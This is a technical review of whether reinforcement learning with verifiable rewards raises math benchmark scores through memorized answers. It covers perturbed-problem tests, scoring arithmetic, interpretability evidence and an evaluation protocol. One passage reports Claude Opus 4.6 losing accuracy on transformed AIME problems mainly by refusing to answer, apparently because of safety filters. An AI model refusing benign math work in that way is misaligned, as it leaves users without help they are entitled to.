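5. **Repeat the run with a spurious reward.** The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends this as a standard control. Keep the problems, prompts and number of steps the same, but toss a coin for each reward. On MATH500, this control would leave only 7.7 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 29.1 points to credit to correct answers. If the control improves only on the old test, stored answers are the likely reason. If it improves on new problems too, training has probably brought out a format or skill that the model already had. Use several random seeds and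 compare the averages, because a single lucky run can gain more than 60 points.

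## Re-testing with changed problems

A model that only looks up stored answers fails when the problem changes, so one way to check for them is to re-test the model on a perturbed benchmark, a version of the test with the numbers, names or wording changed. Truncated questions can show that a model has seen a test, and re-testing with changed problems helps measure how much of its score depends on that.

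### Turning one problem into many

Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, built changed versions of three American mathematics contests: AMC 2023 (AMC23), AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. In one AMC problem, cities A and B are 45 miles apart. Alicia cycles from A towards B at 18 miles per hour, and Beth leaves B at the same time and cycles towards A at 12. The question is how far from A they meet. Together they cover 30 miles per hour, so they meet after 1.5 hours, when Alicia has ridden 27 miles. A template for this problem takes four steps:

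1. **Replace constants with variables.** Alicia's speed becomes *x* and Beth's becomes *y*.
2. **Set the allowed values.** Here *x* lies between 10 and 20, and *y* = 30 − *x*.
3. **Derive the answer as a formula.** Alicia rides 45*x* / (*x* + *y*) miles.
4. **Sample variants.** If *x* is 14, Beth rides at 16 and the answer is 21. If *x* is 20, Beth rides at 10 and the answer is 30.

A model that has memorized 27 will now fail. But the two speeds always add up to 30, so the riders always meet after 1.5 hours, and a model that has memorized that time can still pass. Varying the distance as well would change the meeting time, so memorizing it would no longer be enough to pass.

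The allowed values also keep a problem solvable and about equally hard. Another AMC problem asks for *x* + *y*, where *x* and *y* are positive, *y*³ = *x*² and (*y* − *x*)² = 4*y*². If *k* replaces the 4, the answer is (√*k* + 1)²(√*k* + 2), which is 36 in the original problem. Yao and colleagues allow only 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 for *k*, so the answer is always a whole number. With *k* = 5, the answer would contain a square root, and with *k* = 1/4, the problem would have two answers.

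Not every problem can become a template. Yao and colleagues converted 37 of 40 AMC problems, 24 of 30 from AIME 2024 and 25 of 30 from AIME 2025. They checked the formulas by hand, which matters because one wrong formula spoils every variant of its problem.

### Earlier tests

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) made 50 variants of each of 100 school problems from GSM8K. It reported consistent drops in accuracy across 25 models and concluded that they lacked genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-tested 20 of those models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The variants contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for the change in four of the eight. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a newer small model, scored 78.4% on GSM-Symbolic, below its score on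 ordinary GSM8K.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) rewrote 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways: a simple edit that kept the original method working and a hard edit that made it fail. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% after the simple edits and 78.5% after the hard ones. Newer models have little room left to improve on the unchanged MATH problems. Three score 96% or more on Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), a leaderboard that no longer adds new models.

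### Strict and loose scores

Suppose a problem has *K* variants and the model solves variant *k* with probability *p*ₖ. VAR-MATH uses up to five variants and reports two scores:

loose score = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_K) / *K*

strict score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_K.

The loose score is accuracy averaged over the variants, while the strict score gives credit only when the model answers every variant correctly. Yao and colleagues estimate both by sampling several responses to each variant. They express each drop as a share of the original score, so a fall from 78.6% to 54.9%, which is 23.7 percentage points, counts as a 30.2% drop.

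The table gives their AMC23 results for a base model, which has had no RLVR, and five models trained with reinforcement learning (RL).

| Model | Original | Loose (drop) | Strict (drop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 36.9% | 22.7% (38.5%) | 2.0% (94.5%) |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 58.3% | 49.9% (14.3%) | 28.9% (50.4%) |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9% | 72.0% (2.6%) | 57.0% (22.9%) |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | 61.4% | 52.2% (15.0%) | 33.6% (45.3%) |
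| Light-R1-7B-DS | 78.6% | 75.8% (3.5%) | 54.9% (30.2%) |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6% | 54.4% (17.0%) | 36.8% (43.9%) |

VAR-MATH is best known for reporting that RL-trained models' scores fell by an average of 47.9% on AMC23, 58.8% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025. These are strict drops, and the averages include the base model. Without it, the average drops for the five RL-trained models were 38.5%, 56.6% and 67.4%.

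Even these lower figures greatly overstate memorisation. Take a model that has memorised nothing and solves each of five variants independently 90% of the time. Its strict score is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which is 34% below its ordinary score. For such a model the drop is 1 − *p*^(*K* − 1), so it grows quickly as accuracy falls:

| Chance of solving each variant | Strict score, five variants | Drop |
|---|---|---|
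| 99% | 95% | 4% |
| 90% | 59% | 34% |
| 80% | 33% | 59% |
| 50% | 3% | 94% |

This helps explain why the strict drops are largest on AIME 2025, where most of these models score lowest.

Real models' scores fall less steeply because the models solve some problems almost every time and others almost never. Skywork's strict score was 57%, but it would have been only 19% if the model had the same 72% chance of solving every variant. Even so, about three-quarters of the drop from the original score to the strict score comes from requiring every variant to be right. The five RL-trained models averaged 67.6% on the original AMC23 problems, 60.9% on the changed ones and 42.2% under the strict rule.

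A fairer strict comparison would also pose the original problem five times and require five right answers. The memorisation score from Xie and colleagues has a milder form of the same flaw. With one change per problem, a model that solves every version 90% of the time scores 0.09 without having memorised anything. The strict score is still useful to anyone who needs a consistent model.

### Separating memory from difficulty

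The loose drop avoids this arithmetic, but it can still reflect harder variants. Contest authors choose numbers that work out neatly, and replacements may be less convenient. An evaluator can correct for this by making templates from fresh problems of equal difficulty, which the model cannot have seen:

effect of memory ≈ (old originals − old variants) − (fresh originals − fresh variants).

*MATH-Perturb*, by Huang and colleagues, allows a similar comparison because it draws problems from both the training and test sets of MATH. On training problems, MetaMath-13B's score fell from 32.3% to 7.3% after simple edits to the problems. On test problems, it rose from 5.2% to 7.8%. The formula gives an effect of 27.6 points, which is strong evidence of memorisation. For o1-mini it gives about 3 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 279 problems.

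AIME 2025 can serve as the fresh set for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, since the model's training data ended before the contest. The model's loose drop there was 34.2%, nearly as large as on AMC23, but its score fell only from 4.8% to 3.2%, about half a problem out of 30. Percentage drops are unreliable when the original score is low, so evaluators should also report the drop in percentage points.

The strongest models' results in VAR-MATH are also a reason to suspect difficulty as a cause of the drops. DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3-235B, SEED-THINK and o4-mini-high lost 2.7–5.5% on AIME 2024 under loose scoring and 6.8–8.1% on AIME 2025. If leaked answers were the main cause, the drops should be larger on AIME 2024, the older contest.

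To judge the effect of RLVR, an evaluator needs the same scores from before training. If RLVR only stored or retrieved answers, the model would gain much more on the original problems than on the changed ones. The next table gives each model's gain over Qwen2.5-Math-7B in points, using loose scores for the changed problems.

| Model | AMC23, original | AMC23, changed | AIME 2024, original | AIME 2024, changed |
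|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 21.4 | 27.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 37.0 | 49.3 | 30.7 | 31.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | 24.5 | 29.5 | 13.0 | 12.5 |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 41.7 | 53.1 | 30.0 | 32.7 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 28.7 | 31.7 | 23.2 | 14.4 |

On AMC23, all five models gained more on the changed problems than on the originals. Yao and colleagues conclude that some RL methods rely on superficial heuristics, but this comparison is evidence against that for most of their models. The exception is Oat-Zero on AIME 2024, where its gain was 8.8 points smaller when the numbers changed. This could mean that it had stored answers, although the difference amounts to fewer than three problems.

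The five models did not all start from this base model, so some of the gain may come from other training. A gain that remains when the numbers in the problems change can also come from better formatting, as much of Qwen's improvement did in the one-example study.

RL can also lower accuracy on changed problems. In *From Reasoning to Code*, Pennino et al. (2025) tested models on harder GSM-Symbolic variants. With one worked example in the prompt, 1,500 steps of standard GRPO cut accuracy from 58.8% to 20.1%. With a modified method and no example in the prompt, accuracy rose from 29.8% to 67.3%. Swings this large are a good reason to test more than one prompt before attributing a drop in accuracy to memorization.

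### What different changes test

The cycling problem can illustrate five kinds of change:

| Change | New version | Right answer | What failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Alicia rides at 14 and Beth at 16 | 21 | A stored answer if the model gives 27, otherwise perhaps weak arithmetic |
| Names | Alicia and Beth become Ilvo and Marra | 27 | Dependence on familiar names |
| Wording | The question comes before the facts | 27 | Dependence on the original text, or trouble with the new format |
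| Irrelevant fact | Beth's bicycle has 12 gears | 27 | Trouble deciding which facts matter |
| Method | Beth leaves half an hour after Alicia | 30.6 | Use of a familiar method where it does not apply |

Changing a problem's numbers is the most direct test for a stored answer, because the old answer becomes wrong while the method still works. But a model can also fail because it makes arithmetic mistakes. Długosz and colleagues found that the drop in accuracy for phi-2, a small model, disappeared when it wrote code to do the calculation, so its problem was probably arithmetic.

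Counting how often the old answer comes back is more informative. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took school problems that distilled Qwen models could solve without writing any reasoning, and changed one number in each. In English, the largest model gave the old answer on 32% of the problems when it answered immediately and on 20% when it could reason first. These rates are upper limits, because about 10% of the edits left the answer unchanged and a single match in ten attempts counted.

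**Changing names or wording** leaves the answer at 27, so a model that recognises the problem can still recall it. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't recalling the answer. When Liu and colleagues paraphrased their problems, the same model solved 81% immediately and 99% with reasoning, so it did not depend much on the exact text. The renaming check for verifiers is different because it runs a fixed response on renamed objects.

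When a model fails a problem after irrelevant facts are added, it has usually used a number it should have ignored. This is a real weakness, but a model that hasn't memorized any answers can have it too.

In one *MATH-Perturb* problem, ten people sit at a round table, and the task is to find the chance that three randomly chosen people sit next to each other, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three are chosen in order and the second must sit next to both the first and the third, which lowers the chance to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors from o1-mini and 20 from Claude, and attributed 40% and 25% of them, respectively, to memorised methods or assumptions.

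Such a model may have learned an algorithm but not when to use it. Hard edits also make problems more difficult, which by itself lowers scores. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) rewrote AMC and AIME problems to be harder. Scores fell by an average of 21.7% across 26 models, and even GPT-5 did worse.

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of arithmetic, for example by making "+" mean multiplication. Given 512 examples but no statement of the rule, GPT-5 scored 87.7% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 51.3%. Qwen reached 81.7% with the rule stated and no examples, so working out the rule was harder for it than applying it. A model that ignores the new rules still scores about 20%, because that share of the changed sums keep their usual answer, as 2 + 2 does when "+" means multiplication.

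An edit can also make a problem impossible, in which case the right response is to say so. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), mild and moderate changes had little effect, but o4-mini's score fell from 98% to 65% at the level that included impossible premises. Such edits mainly test whether a model checks the question before answering it.

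### Results for models from 2026

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 text transformations to problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. These included reversing the letters in every word, mixing two problems word by word, and writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. When a transformation needed decoding, the prompt explained how to undo it.

| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
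|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude's score fell mostly because it refused to answer, and Golikov and colleagues suspect its safety filters caused the refusals. The open models struggled with the text itself. When every other line of the AIME 2024 problems was written backwards, Gemini scored 99% and Qwen3 only 16%.

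These results provide little evidence for or against stored answers. The numbers and answers never change, so GPT-5.4 could in principle decode a problem and then output a memorized answer. Qwen3 might be able to solve a problem that it failed to decode. Scoring the decoded text separately from the answer would help distinguish these cases.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about memory in a recent model. They took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. They also made ten fictional versions of each text with new names, dates and numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% on the original texts to 92.3% on the fictional ones. All nine models tested did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed.

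Yet only 2% of Claude's wrong answers to those questions matched the old answer, and the rate was between 1% and about 3% for every model. Familiar material seems to help models reason, but they rarely repeat a stored answer. But the test covers reading comprehension, and a model could behave differently on a contest problem it had practised hundreds of times.

A drop of a few points can also come from errors in the test. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked six physics benchmarks and found that benchmark errors explained 63% of the audited cases in which a model's answer had been marked wrong. Errors in the answer key may account for a larger share of a better model's apparent mistakes.

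### A protocol

**A re-test needs at least 100 templates, and about 300 to detect small drops.** If new numbers turn 15% of a model's answers from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, its accuracy drops by 10 points. With one attempt at each version, the 95% margin of error on that drop is about 16 points for 30 templates, 9 for 100 and 5 for 300.

**Each template should have about ten variants, with one to four attempts at each.** For the loose score, a new variant is more useful than another attempt at an old one, because it also averages out differences between variants. The original problem should get as many attempts as all its variants together. The variants should exclude the original values, because including them can make a drop look slightly smaller than it is. VAR-MATH's allowed values for *k*, for example, include the original 4.

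A second person or program should check the answers by solving a sample of variants without using the formula. Every change to a problem's numbers should also change its answer, because otherwise a remembered answer will still count as right.

**Error bars should come from resampling whole problems.** VAR-MATH resamples responses to a fixed set of problems, so its error bars omit the variation that comes from the choice of problems. Długosz and colleagues drew 2,000 random samples of templates, keeping each template's variants together, and Tighidet and colleagues resampled whole documents. Significance tests should also correct for the number of models tested, because among 20 models with no real drop, about one will appear to have a significant change at the usual 5% level.

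**Control the difficulty.** Variants should need the same number of steps and have numbers and answers of similar size. Długosz and colleagues also adjust for what remains with a statistical model,

log-odds of a right answer = *d* + β*V* + γ*L*,

where *d* is the template's own difficulty and *V* is 1 for a variant and 0 for the original. *L* is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question, adjusted to average zero. Multiplying all three numbers in the cycling problem by ten would raise *L* by 3. If β is still clearly negative after this adjustment, larger numbers do not explain the drop. Templates made from fresh problems can catch other differences in difficulty.

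Evaluators should first report the loose score for the models before and after RLVR. The main result should be the gain on the original problems beside the gain on the changed ones, in percentage points with error bars. If evaluators also report a strict score, they should state the number of variants, since a model that solves each variant 90% of the time scores 59% with five variants but only 35% with ten. They should also report how many wrong answers match the original problem's answer, because more matches than expected by chance are the most direct sign of recall.

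## Looking inside the model for stored answers

A model that gives the old answer to a changed problem has probably recalled that answer. But when a model answers the original problem correctly, its output can't show whether it recalled the answer or worked it out, so researchers have looked for the difference in its internal computation. They can fully describe how a tiny network adds by rotation, but nobody has such a description of a language model solving a contest problem. Each of the tools they use instead gives only partial evidence.

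### How a model subtracts in one step

Given "226 − 68 =", Llama 3 8B can answer 158 without writing out any steps. Nikankin and colleagues used this problem to study how language models do arithmetic. Information passes through the model's 32 layers in turn. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text, and an MLP, whose thousands of neurons process the information at each position.

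Activation patching shows which parts of the model affect its answer. The researchers run the model on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and save its activations, the numbers each part produces. They then run it on 226 − 68 but swap in the saved activations for one part. If the model becomes less likely to answer 158, or more likely to answer 38, that part affects the answer. Most of the MLPs did, but only a few attention heads did.

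Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a layer's activations, could predict the right answer reliably only from layer 16 onwards, so the model assembles its answer in the second half of its layers. The logit lens takes activations from inside the model and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's output into words. Nikankin and colleagues used it to see which numbers each important neuron made more likely.

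Most of these neurons followed a narrow rule. One was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it made numbers in that range more likely. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that other neurons respond to remainders, digit patterns or two equal inputs. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 also fits the third. A model that combined rules in this way could answer 226 − 68 without having stored the answer or borrowing digit by digit.

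When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems where that type's rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Each rule helps, but the others partly make up for its loss. The model's mistakes came more from rules that favoured the right answer too weakly than from missing rules.

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) later identified separate groups among these neurons for units, tens and hundreds. In one test, while the model was solving 347 + 231 (578), the researchers replaced the activations of its units group with those from 261 + 512 (773), and the model answered 573. On additions without carrying, swaps like this changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 69% for hundreds. The rates were about half as high in the much larger Llama 3 70B.

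*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes that three mid-sized models place numbers on a helix and add them by a method like the rotation in small networks. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes researchers as divided over whether models use algorithms or heuristics. The findings are easier to reconcile than this division suggests, since a neuron that favours results ending in 8 could belong to a group that handles the units digit. Even a fairly orderly method can be unreliable. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a model of arithmetic errors in which answers to ten-digit sums are often off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal over a digit boundary.

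These studies concern what models learn in pretraining, but they complicate any search for stored answers after RLVR. Training could improve arithmetic by strengthening a few partial rules, which would be neither a lookup table nor the standard procedure of carrying digits. A researcher who expects one or the other could easily mislabel these rules.

### The evidence for a memory circuit in Qwen

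Yan and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to find stored answers after RLVR. They studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with spurious rewards had raised its MATH500 score.

They first measured perplexity, which is high when a text is surprising to the model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token).

A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. As Qwen trained for 150 steps with rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity on the right answers to MATH500 problems fell, while its perplexity on the full text rose. For Llama and OLMo, both rose. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than Qwen, Qwen's answer perplexity stayed high.

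The fall in perplexity on answers is stronger evidence than the rise on full text, because the rewards could not have taught Qwen those answers. Yan and colleagues compare the rise with a pattern that *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found in supervised training. There, perplexity on the reference solutions to GSM8K test problems rose to 4.5 times its earlier level, while accuracy stayed at about 76%. Accuracy on less familiar tests was only 2.1 points lower. Much of the rise may therefore reflect the model's shift toward its own way of writing a solution.

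Yan and colleagues then looked for the layers responsible. They labelled a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and as stable if the model got it right both times. "Suspect" is a safer word than "leaked", because the label is based only on the change from wrong to right.

Patching activations from the trained model into the untrained one restored much of the accuracy when done at any layer up to 20, but much less at layer 21 and later. The MLPs contributed more than the attention heads. A linear probe was best at distinguishing suspect problems from stable ones at layer 20. Another measure, based on replacing parts of each MLP with averages, peaked at layers 21 and 22, but it shows how much the output depends on a layer rather than how much training changed that layer.

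Yan and colleagues used the logit lens to look more closely at one problem whose answer is 4. In a successful attempt, an early signal appeared at layer 19 and faded at layers 21 and 22, before a strong push towards "4" at layer 23. In an attempt that ended in 3, the later layers still pushed towards "4", but the signal at layer 19 was weaker. They conclude that layers 18–20 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer and that layers 21–22 adapt the model's activations to it. However, the later layers might also push towards "4" if the model had just worked out that answer in its written solution.

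The most direct test resets layers by restoring their MLP weights to the values they had before training. The table shows accuracy on the suspect problems, with dashes for combinations that Yan and colleagues do not report.

| Model | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78% | 50% |
| After training | 98% | 88% |
| After training, layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| After training, layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
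| Before training, with trained layers 18–20 | – | 42% |
| Before training, with trained layers 21–22 | 80% | 32% |
| Before training, with trained layers 18–22 | – | 46% |

Resetting layers 18–20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath, while accuracy on stable problems hardly changed. Putting the trained layers 18–22 into the untrained model lowered its MinervaMath accuracy from 50% to 46%. These layers therefore contribute to the gain but cannot produce it alone. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the retrieval also partly involves other layers.

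### Whether the suspect problems had leaked

Yan and colleagues selected MATH500 problems that the untrained model got wrong, but in a separate test the same model solved 78% of them. It must have been solving many of these problems on some attempts and not on others. If a model solves a problem half the time and training changes nothing, there is still a 25% chance that it gets the problem wrong before training and right after. In a smaller check with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the trained model solved only 39.5% of its 38 suspect problems, even though a problem counted as suspect only if the model had solved it after training.

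In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined a similar group of 29 GSM8K problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed them when it always chose its most likely next token, but solved them after ordinary reinforcement learning. Before this training, the model already solved them 23.5% of the time with random sampling, and solved every one at least once in 64 attempts. A change from wrong to right could therefore reflect a stored answer, a method that has become more reliable, or better formatting.

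The selection also makes the groups unequal. Stable problems are easier on average, so almost any damage to the model should hurt the suspect problems more, and the probe at layer 20 could be detecting difficulty instead of memory. LiveMathBench provides a partial check, because its problems cannot have leaked. On the LiveMathBench problems that had changed from wrong to right, accuracy stayed at 70% under every reset, which is evidence against damage as the whole explanation. But the stable problems on LiveMathBench were more sensitive to the resets, which neither explanation predicts. Yan and colleagues attribute this to other differences between the two groups.

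The MinervaMath result is also hard to reconcile with the memory account. Resetting layers 18–20 lowered the score by more points on MinervaMath than on MATH500, although the truncated-question test had found many memorised problems in MATH500 and almost none in MinervaMath. If the layers retrieve leaked answers, the larger drop should probably be on MATH500.

### The gated test

Yan and colleagues also tried to suppress retrieval only on problems where they suspected it. They scored each problem with a probe at layer 19, and if it scored higher than 99% of control problems, they halved the activity of 50 selected neurons in that layer.

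| Problems | Intervention used | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, suspect | 79 of 128 | 100% | 85% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 30% | 30% |
| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21% | 21% |
| OlymMATH, easy | 0 of 100 | 7% | 7% |
| OmniMATH sample | 3 of 100 | 36% | 35% |

The intervention made the model fail 19 problems it had previously solved. The model still solved the other 60 problems that triggered the intervention and the 49 that didn't trigger it. These 109 successes may depend on memory elsewhere in the model, or on no memory at all.

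The reported *p*-value of 3.81 × 10⁻⁶ makes the 19 losses look more decisive than they are. It is the chance of 19 changes all going the same way if gains and losses are equally likely, but gains were impossible because the model answered every problem in the group correctly to begin with. A better comparison would be to halve the activity of 50 other neurons in the same layer and count the losses.

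The AIME 2025 score stayed the same because the probe never triggered the intervention there. This shows that the probe can distinguish many MATH500 problems from newer ones, perhaps by their style or difficulty, but it doesn't show that the intervention leaves reasoning intact. An earlier experiment tests this better because it changed the activity of selected neurons on every problem. At layer 18, these changes raised or lowered accuracy on the contaminated tests by about 4 points and had no consistent effect on the clean test. However, the selection favoured neurons that promote the correct answer, and weakening those could also hurt an answer the model had worked out.

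Qwen3-8B does not fully show the pattern either. Its logit-lens results looked similar, but its patching results resembled those of Llama and OLMo.

Together with the truncated-question results, this makes retrieval a plausible cause of part of Qwen2.5-Math's gain on MATH500 under spurious rewards. It establishes very little about ordinary RLVR, because Yan and colleagues examined the layers only after training with spurious rewards. Correct rewards could also strengthen retrieval, since a recalled right answer earns full reward, but they also reward reasoning that leads to the right answer.

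### What ordinary reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning changes relatively few weights. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the changed weights are spread across nearly all parts of the network, and that training only those weights produces nearly the same model. The small number of changes does not imply that the model learned a general method. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that supervised training also changes few weights when its examples resemble what the model would write anyway.

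The Countdown experiment by Ye and colleagues is more informative because it connects weight changes to results on new problems. The strongest component of each change was enough to reach nearly the same test accuracy. But it is only a small part of the total change, so Ye and colleagues had to scale it up in the finished models before it had an effect.

Changes in the model's output are also concentrated in a small share of tokens. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, the Qwen Pilot Team (2026) had an untrained model write solutions to AIME 2024 problems but replaced some of its tokens with the trained model's choices. Replacing about 10% was enough to match the trained model's accuracy. The trained model may have learned to choose better steps, but a few tokens could also be enough to steer a model towards a remembered solution.

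Du and colleagues examined what the changes represent using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, short training mainly strengthened features for arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas. Adding these features to the untrained model raised the share of right answers in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. After 2,000 further training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved more than formatting.

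*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* comes closest to separating shortcuts from procedures. Training on easy problems strengthened features associated with direct answers and basic calculation, and weakened those associated with deliberation. Medium problems strengthened features for both calculation and multi-step reasoning. The hard problems that did harm tended to weaken reasoning features or strengthen superficial ones, such as those for the letters that name points in geometry. But each feature's label comes from the words on which it is active, so a direct-answer feature could be active whether the model recalls 158 or works it out in one step, as Llama does.

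Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used the same selection rule as Yan and colleagues but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained models on mathematics, then collected questions from other subjects that the models got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after, treating these as examples of generalisation. They found 50 features in one Qwen model and 16 in another that were more active on all five tests after training. Switching these features off made 14–46% of the right answers wrong, and strengthening them in the models from before reinforcement learning corrected 13–56% of the wrong answers.

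The selection is a problem here too, because the first number could only fall and the second could only rise. The questions are multiple-choice, mostly with four options, so switching from a wrong answer to another option at random would be right about a third of the time. For the smaller model, strengthening the features corrected 21–38% of the answers, so much of that effect could come from just changing the answer. The features also affected results on two tests that were not used to find them, which is better evidence that they are not tied to particular questions.

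A change inside the model that helps on one test but not on another doesn't prove that the model has memorized answers. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) identified attention heads that became important on GSM8K during GRPO training. Making them 1.3 times as active raised the MATH score from 56 to 60 but lowered scores on AIME 2024 and AMC.

### A test that could separate memory from method

None of these studies can show whether a particular right answer after ordinary RLVR came from memory or from a procedure. To tell the two apart, researchers need examples of each whose origin they already know. *Select and Improve* (2026) used this kind of control by teaching models to reason forwards, backwards or both ways before applying reinforcement learning. The model that had been taught both strategies learned to use forward reasoning for one type of problem and backward reasoning for the other. Because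 the researchers knew what they had taught, they could identify this as selection between existing strategies.

Researchers could create examples of stored answers by running RLVR on some problems with arbitrary labels that the model occasionally guesses. No method produces those labels reliably, so a model that learns them all must have stored them. New problems that the model solves equally often could serve as examples of procedures. Researchers could then look for neurons whose removal makes the model stop producing the arbitrary labels but does not affect its accuracy on the new problems, and remove randomly chosen neurons as a control.

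The last step would be to switch off the same neurons and test the model on a real benchmark and on versions of its problems with changed numbers. If the model failed the original problems but still solved equally difficult variants, that would be strong evidence that it had been recalling the original answers.

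## Deciding how much a reported gain shows

Few people who have to judge a reported gain can trace a model's neurons, but easier checks are often enough. In the spurious-reward experiments by Shao and colleagues, RLVR with correct answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 29.1 points, from 49.4% to 78.5%. This gain is a good worked example because researchers have tried most of the available checks on this model.

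### One gain, starting with the cheapest check

Checking whether chance explains the gain takes only arithmetic on the published scores. The gain is about 145 problems out of 500, or 29 percentage points, and the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points. This rules out chance but no other explanation.

**Trying a better prompt on the untrained model** takes 500 responses. Shao's group used an irrelevant prompt and scored 19.4 points higher than with Qwen's default prompt, which would leave about 10 of the 29 points unexplained by the prompt. So RLVR did not have to teach the model 29 points' worth of mathematics. The prompt may have brought out existing skill, made the answers readable, or helped the model recall memorized material.

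Checking whether the model can complete **truncated questions** takes another 500 short responses. The untrained model completed 54.6% of the MATH500 questions word for word, so MATH500 is not a clean test for it, and stored answers are a serious possibility. A developer can recalculate the gain on the 227 problems the model could not complete. If the gain is just as large there, retrieval is probably not the main cause.

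**Testing on new problems or changed numbers** takes more work, because someone has to collect or write the problems. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on freshly generated calculations. In VAR-MATH, most of the RL-trained models gained at least as much on changed contest problems as on the originals under loose scoring. So RLVR with correct rewards can do more than retrieve answers. But these results come from other tests and don't show how much of the MATH500 gain was retrieval.

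**Sampling the untrained model hundreds of times per problem** takes a lot of compute. Calculating pass@256 on MATH500 requires at least 128,000 responses. If the untrained model already solves nearly every problem at least once, RLVR has mostly made it more reliable, either at reasoning or at recalling answers.

**A second training run with random rewards** usually takes the most compute. For this model it gave 21.4 points, which leaves 7.7 that depend on correct rewards. Subtracting the prompt's 19.4 points as well would be a mistake, because the gains from the two controls add up to more than the whole gain and so must overlap.

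After all six checks, roughly 8 to 10 of the 29 points gained can't be explained without correct rewards. The rest could come from format, existing skill or memory, in unknown proportions. Someone who only wants to know how the model will do on new problems can skip most of these checks and test it on new problems.

### Does RLVR add ability or make it more reliable?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RLVR-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On MinervaMath, the 32-billion-weight Qwen base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

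Yue and colleagues also trained a model on 2,000 competition problems. Its pass@1 on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but its pass@256 fell. They take this fall as a sign that the model could solve a narrower range of problems. On AIME 2024, the untrained model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. They conclude that current RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach, but adds no new kinds of reasoning.

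The size of the network does not cause the limit. After training on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B outperformed its untrained version at every number of attempts. DeepSeek-R1's solutions gave it material to learn from that its own rollouts might never have contained.

Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) reply that RLVR promotes correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses. If so, some of the untrained model's success at large *k* comes from lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picks one at random has a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1,024 of 64%.

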